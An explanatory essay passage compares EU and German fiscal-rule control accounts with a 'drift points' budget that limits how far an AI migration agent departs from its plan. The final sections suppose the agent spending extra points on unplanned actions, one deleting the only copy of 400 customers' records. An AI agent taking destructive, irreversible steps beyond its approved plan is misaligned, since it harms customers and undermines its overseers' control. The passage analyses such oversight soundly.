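- the country enters a procedure for serious economic imbalances
- objective circumstances prevent it from carrying out the plan
- a new government takes office

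The Netherlands is an example of the last case. At the end of 2025, its spending exceeded the old path by 1.0% of national output. The Dutch government submitted a revised plan after a general election, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Spring Package* (2026). For 2026, the Commission forecast an excess of only 0.1% over the new path.

A newly elected government has good reason to make its own plan, and the Commission still publishes the final result under the old one. The regulation published by the Council of the EU also limits how much a country can gain by revising its plan. The Commission's new reference path must not postpone the required savings and, as a rule, must not reduce them. But the country doesn't have to repay earlier overspending.

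The EU does require repayment in one situation, when a country enters an excessive deficit procedure because of its debt. The country's corrective path must then normally make up the accumulated excess within the original period, although the Council can allow longer if that isn't feasible.

### An exception for defence

In 2025 the EU activated an escape clause to let countries spend more on defence. Until 2028, a participating country may exceed its spending path by as much as its defence spending has risen since a reference year, up to 1.5% of national output. By June 2026, 17 countries were using the clause, and Spain was waiting for the Council's approval.

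The Commission calculates the ordinary balance and then an "augmented" one, which counts only the excess that the clause doesn't cover, as the European Commission's *Fiscal Statistical Tables* (2026) explain. Five of the 17 countries were more than 0.6% over their paths at the end of 2025. After the allowance for defence, only Bulgaria and Croatia were. The June 2026 assessment published by the Council of the EU gives these balances as a percentage of national output:

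| Country | 2025 before allowance | 2025 after allowance | 2026 forecast before allowance | 2026 forecast after allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Lithuania | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Croatia | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Poland | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Hungary | 0.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

Publishing both balances lets anyone see how much the exception matters. Poland, for example, complied only because of it.

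The reference year is 2021 for 15 of the 17 countries, so increases in defence spending that they made before the clause took effect also count. The Commission notes that Estonia made most of its increase in earlier years, yet the clause covers its forecast excess of 1.5% in 2026. A country can therefore use an allowance based on past defence increases for new spending on something else.

Countries don't have to repay the excess the clause covers. The Commission only expects them to use the time until 2028 to adjust their budgets to higher defence spending. Repayment might be unreasonable, since the military threat could last for decades. But a lasting need belongs in the ordinary budget, and the clause lets governments put off deciding which taxes to raise or which other spending to cut.

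In June 2026, after war in the Middle East had disrupted energy markets, the Commission proposed extending the clause to measures that reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels. These could use up to 0.3% of output a year and 0.6% in total, within the existing 1.5% cap. But under a footnote to the proposal, countries that have already used their full allowance could get "temporary and limited additional flexibility". If a country received the full 0.6% on top, its effective limit would rise to 2.1%, although the official cap would still be 1.5%.

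### Germany's overdraft

Germany's debt brake, which followed the Swiss model, also has a control account. After each year, officials use actual economic growth to recalculate how much the federal government was allowed to borrow, and record the difference between that limit and what it borrowed. The constitution requires repayment once the accumulated excess passes 1.5% of national output, and an ordinary law lowers this threshold to 1%.

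The law limits the pace of repayment too. The government's borrowing limit falls by the amount of the excess above 1% of output, but by no more than 0.35% of output a year, and only when the economy is improving. If the excess reached 1.6%, the government would repay 0.35% in the first good year and 0.25% in the second, and could then stop with 1% still outstanding. *Zur Bedeutung eines positiven Saldos des Kontrollkontos für die Nettoneuverschuldung des Bundes* (2015), a paper by the German parliament's research service, compares this to an overdraft.

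Some overdraft can be justified because budget forecasts are never exact and correcting every small error would disrupt public services. But a government that expects never to have to repay the first 1% can treat it as extra borrowing room.

Germany's account also built up large credits between 2011 and 2015, because the government borrowed much less than its limits allowed. The limits were still falling toward 0.35% of output. Officials had based these temporary limits on the high deficit of 2010, so the limit for 2011 was 1.9%. The Bundesbank objected in 2012 that the credits would weaken the duty to repay. With a credit of 2%, for example, a government could exceed later limits by a total of 3% before it had to repay anything.

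The research service concluded that the government could not use the credit to plan extra borrowing, because the credit was only "virtual" and came from loans the government had never taken out. The credit still provides a cushion against accidental overruns, so setting the account to zero at the end of such a transition would tighten the cap.

### A 15-point exception for the migration

Suppose the migration agent has used all 60 of its drift points and needs 15 more. The head of engineering grants an exception, the cap stays at 60, and the auditor records a debt of 15 points in a separate account. The next two jobs get caps of 52.5 points each instead of 60, which repays the debt.

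| What the company does | Migration | Next job | Job after that | Total allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Grants an exception and requires repayment | 75 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 180 |
| Grants an exception without repayment | 75 | 60 | 60 | 195 |
| Raises the cap permanently | 75 | 75 | 75 | 225 |

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's separate allowance for approved actions also leaves the main budget unchanged, but it doesn't reduce later budgets.

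Repayment is easier to enforce than a refusal mid-migration, when stopping could waste the work already done. Before work on the next job begins, its planners learn that they have 52.5 points, so they can choose a smaller or safer plan. Repayment also discourages planners from calling a 75-point plan a 60-point plan, if the same team has to repay. If the points came out of another department's jobs, repayment would give the migration team no reason to be careful.

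Repayment does not lower total use if the later jobs would not have needed the points they give up. If those jobs use 40 points each, the three jobs use 155 points with the exception, compared with 140 without it. The account shows the exception as repaid even though the total is 15 points higher, so the auditor should also report the points actually used.

Later jobs may need more than their reduced caps. If each needs 65 points and the company grants another exception every time, the debt grows by at least 5 points a job, however carefully the auditor records it. The company could limit the debt to 20 points and refuse non-urgent exceptions until the team has repaid the last one. The auditor should keep the account open when the team gets a new agent or a new plan. The head of engineering should not be able to extend the deadline alone.

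### Harm that repayment can't undo

Repayment suits public debt because a franc repaid in 2035 cancels a franc borrowed in 2020, apart from the interest. Drift points only measure departures from a plan, and two departures assigned the same number of points can do very different damage.

Suppose the agent spends its 15 extra points on three actions outside the plan, and one of them deletes the only copy of 400 customers' records. The next two jobs stay within 52.5 points, so the account returns to zero. The careful work on those jobs may benefit other customers, but it doesn't restore the deleted records or help the 400 customers affected.

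Even without a disaster, concentrating drift in one job can do more harm than spreading it out. If harm rises with the square of the points used in each job, three jobs of 60 points cause 3 × 60² = 10,800 units of harm. One job of 75 points and two of 52.5 use the same 180 points but cause 11,137.5 units, about 3% more. If the migration became unsafe above 70 points, the difference could be much larger.

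The company should therefore ask whether the agent can reverse an action before asking how many points the action uses. The agent can often complete a skipped check later, and the auditor can require it to do so as well as repay the points. An irreversible action needs a separate decision about the damage. In the midnight disk failure, a repair might permanently overwrite some records, while waiting until morning might lose the whole database. The engineer on duty may be right to approve the repair because it would save more records than it destroys, but being able to repay the points from a later job doesn't justify the damage.
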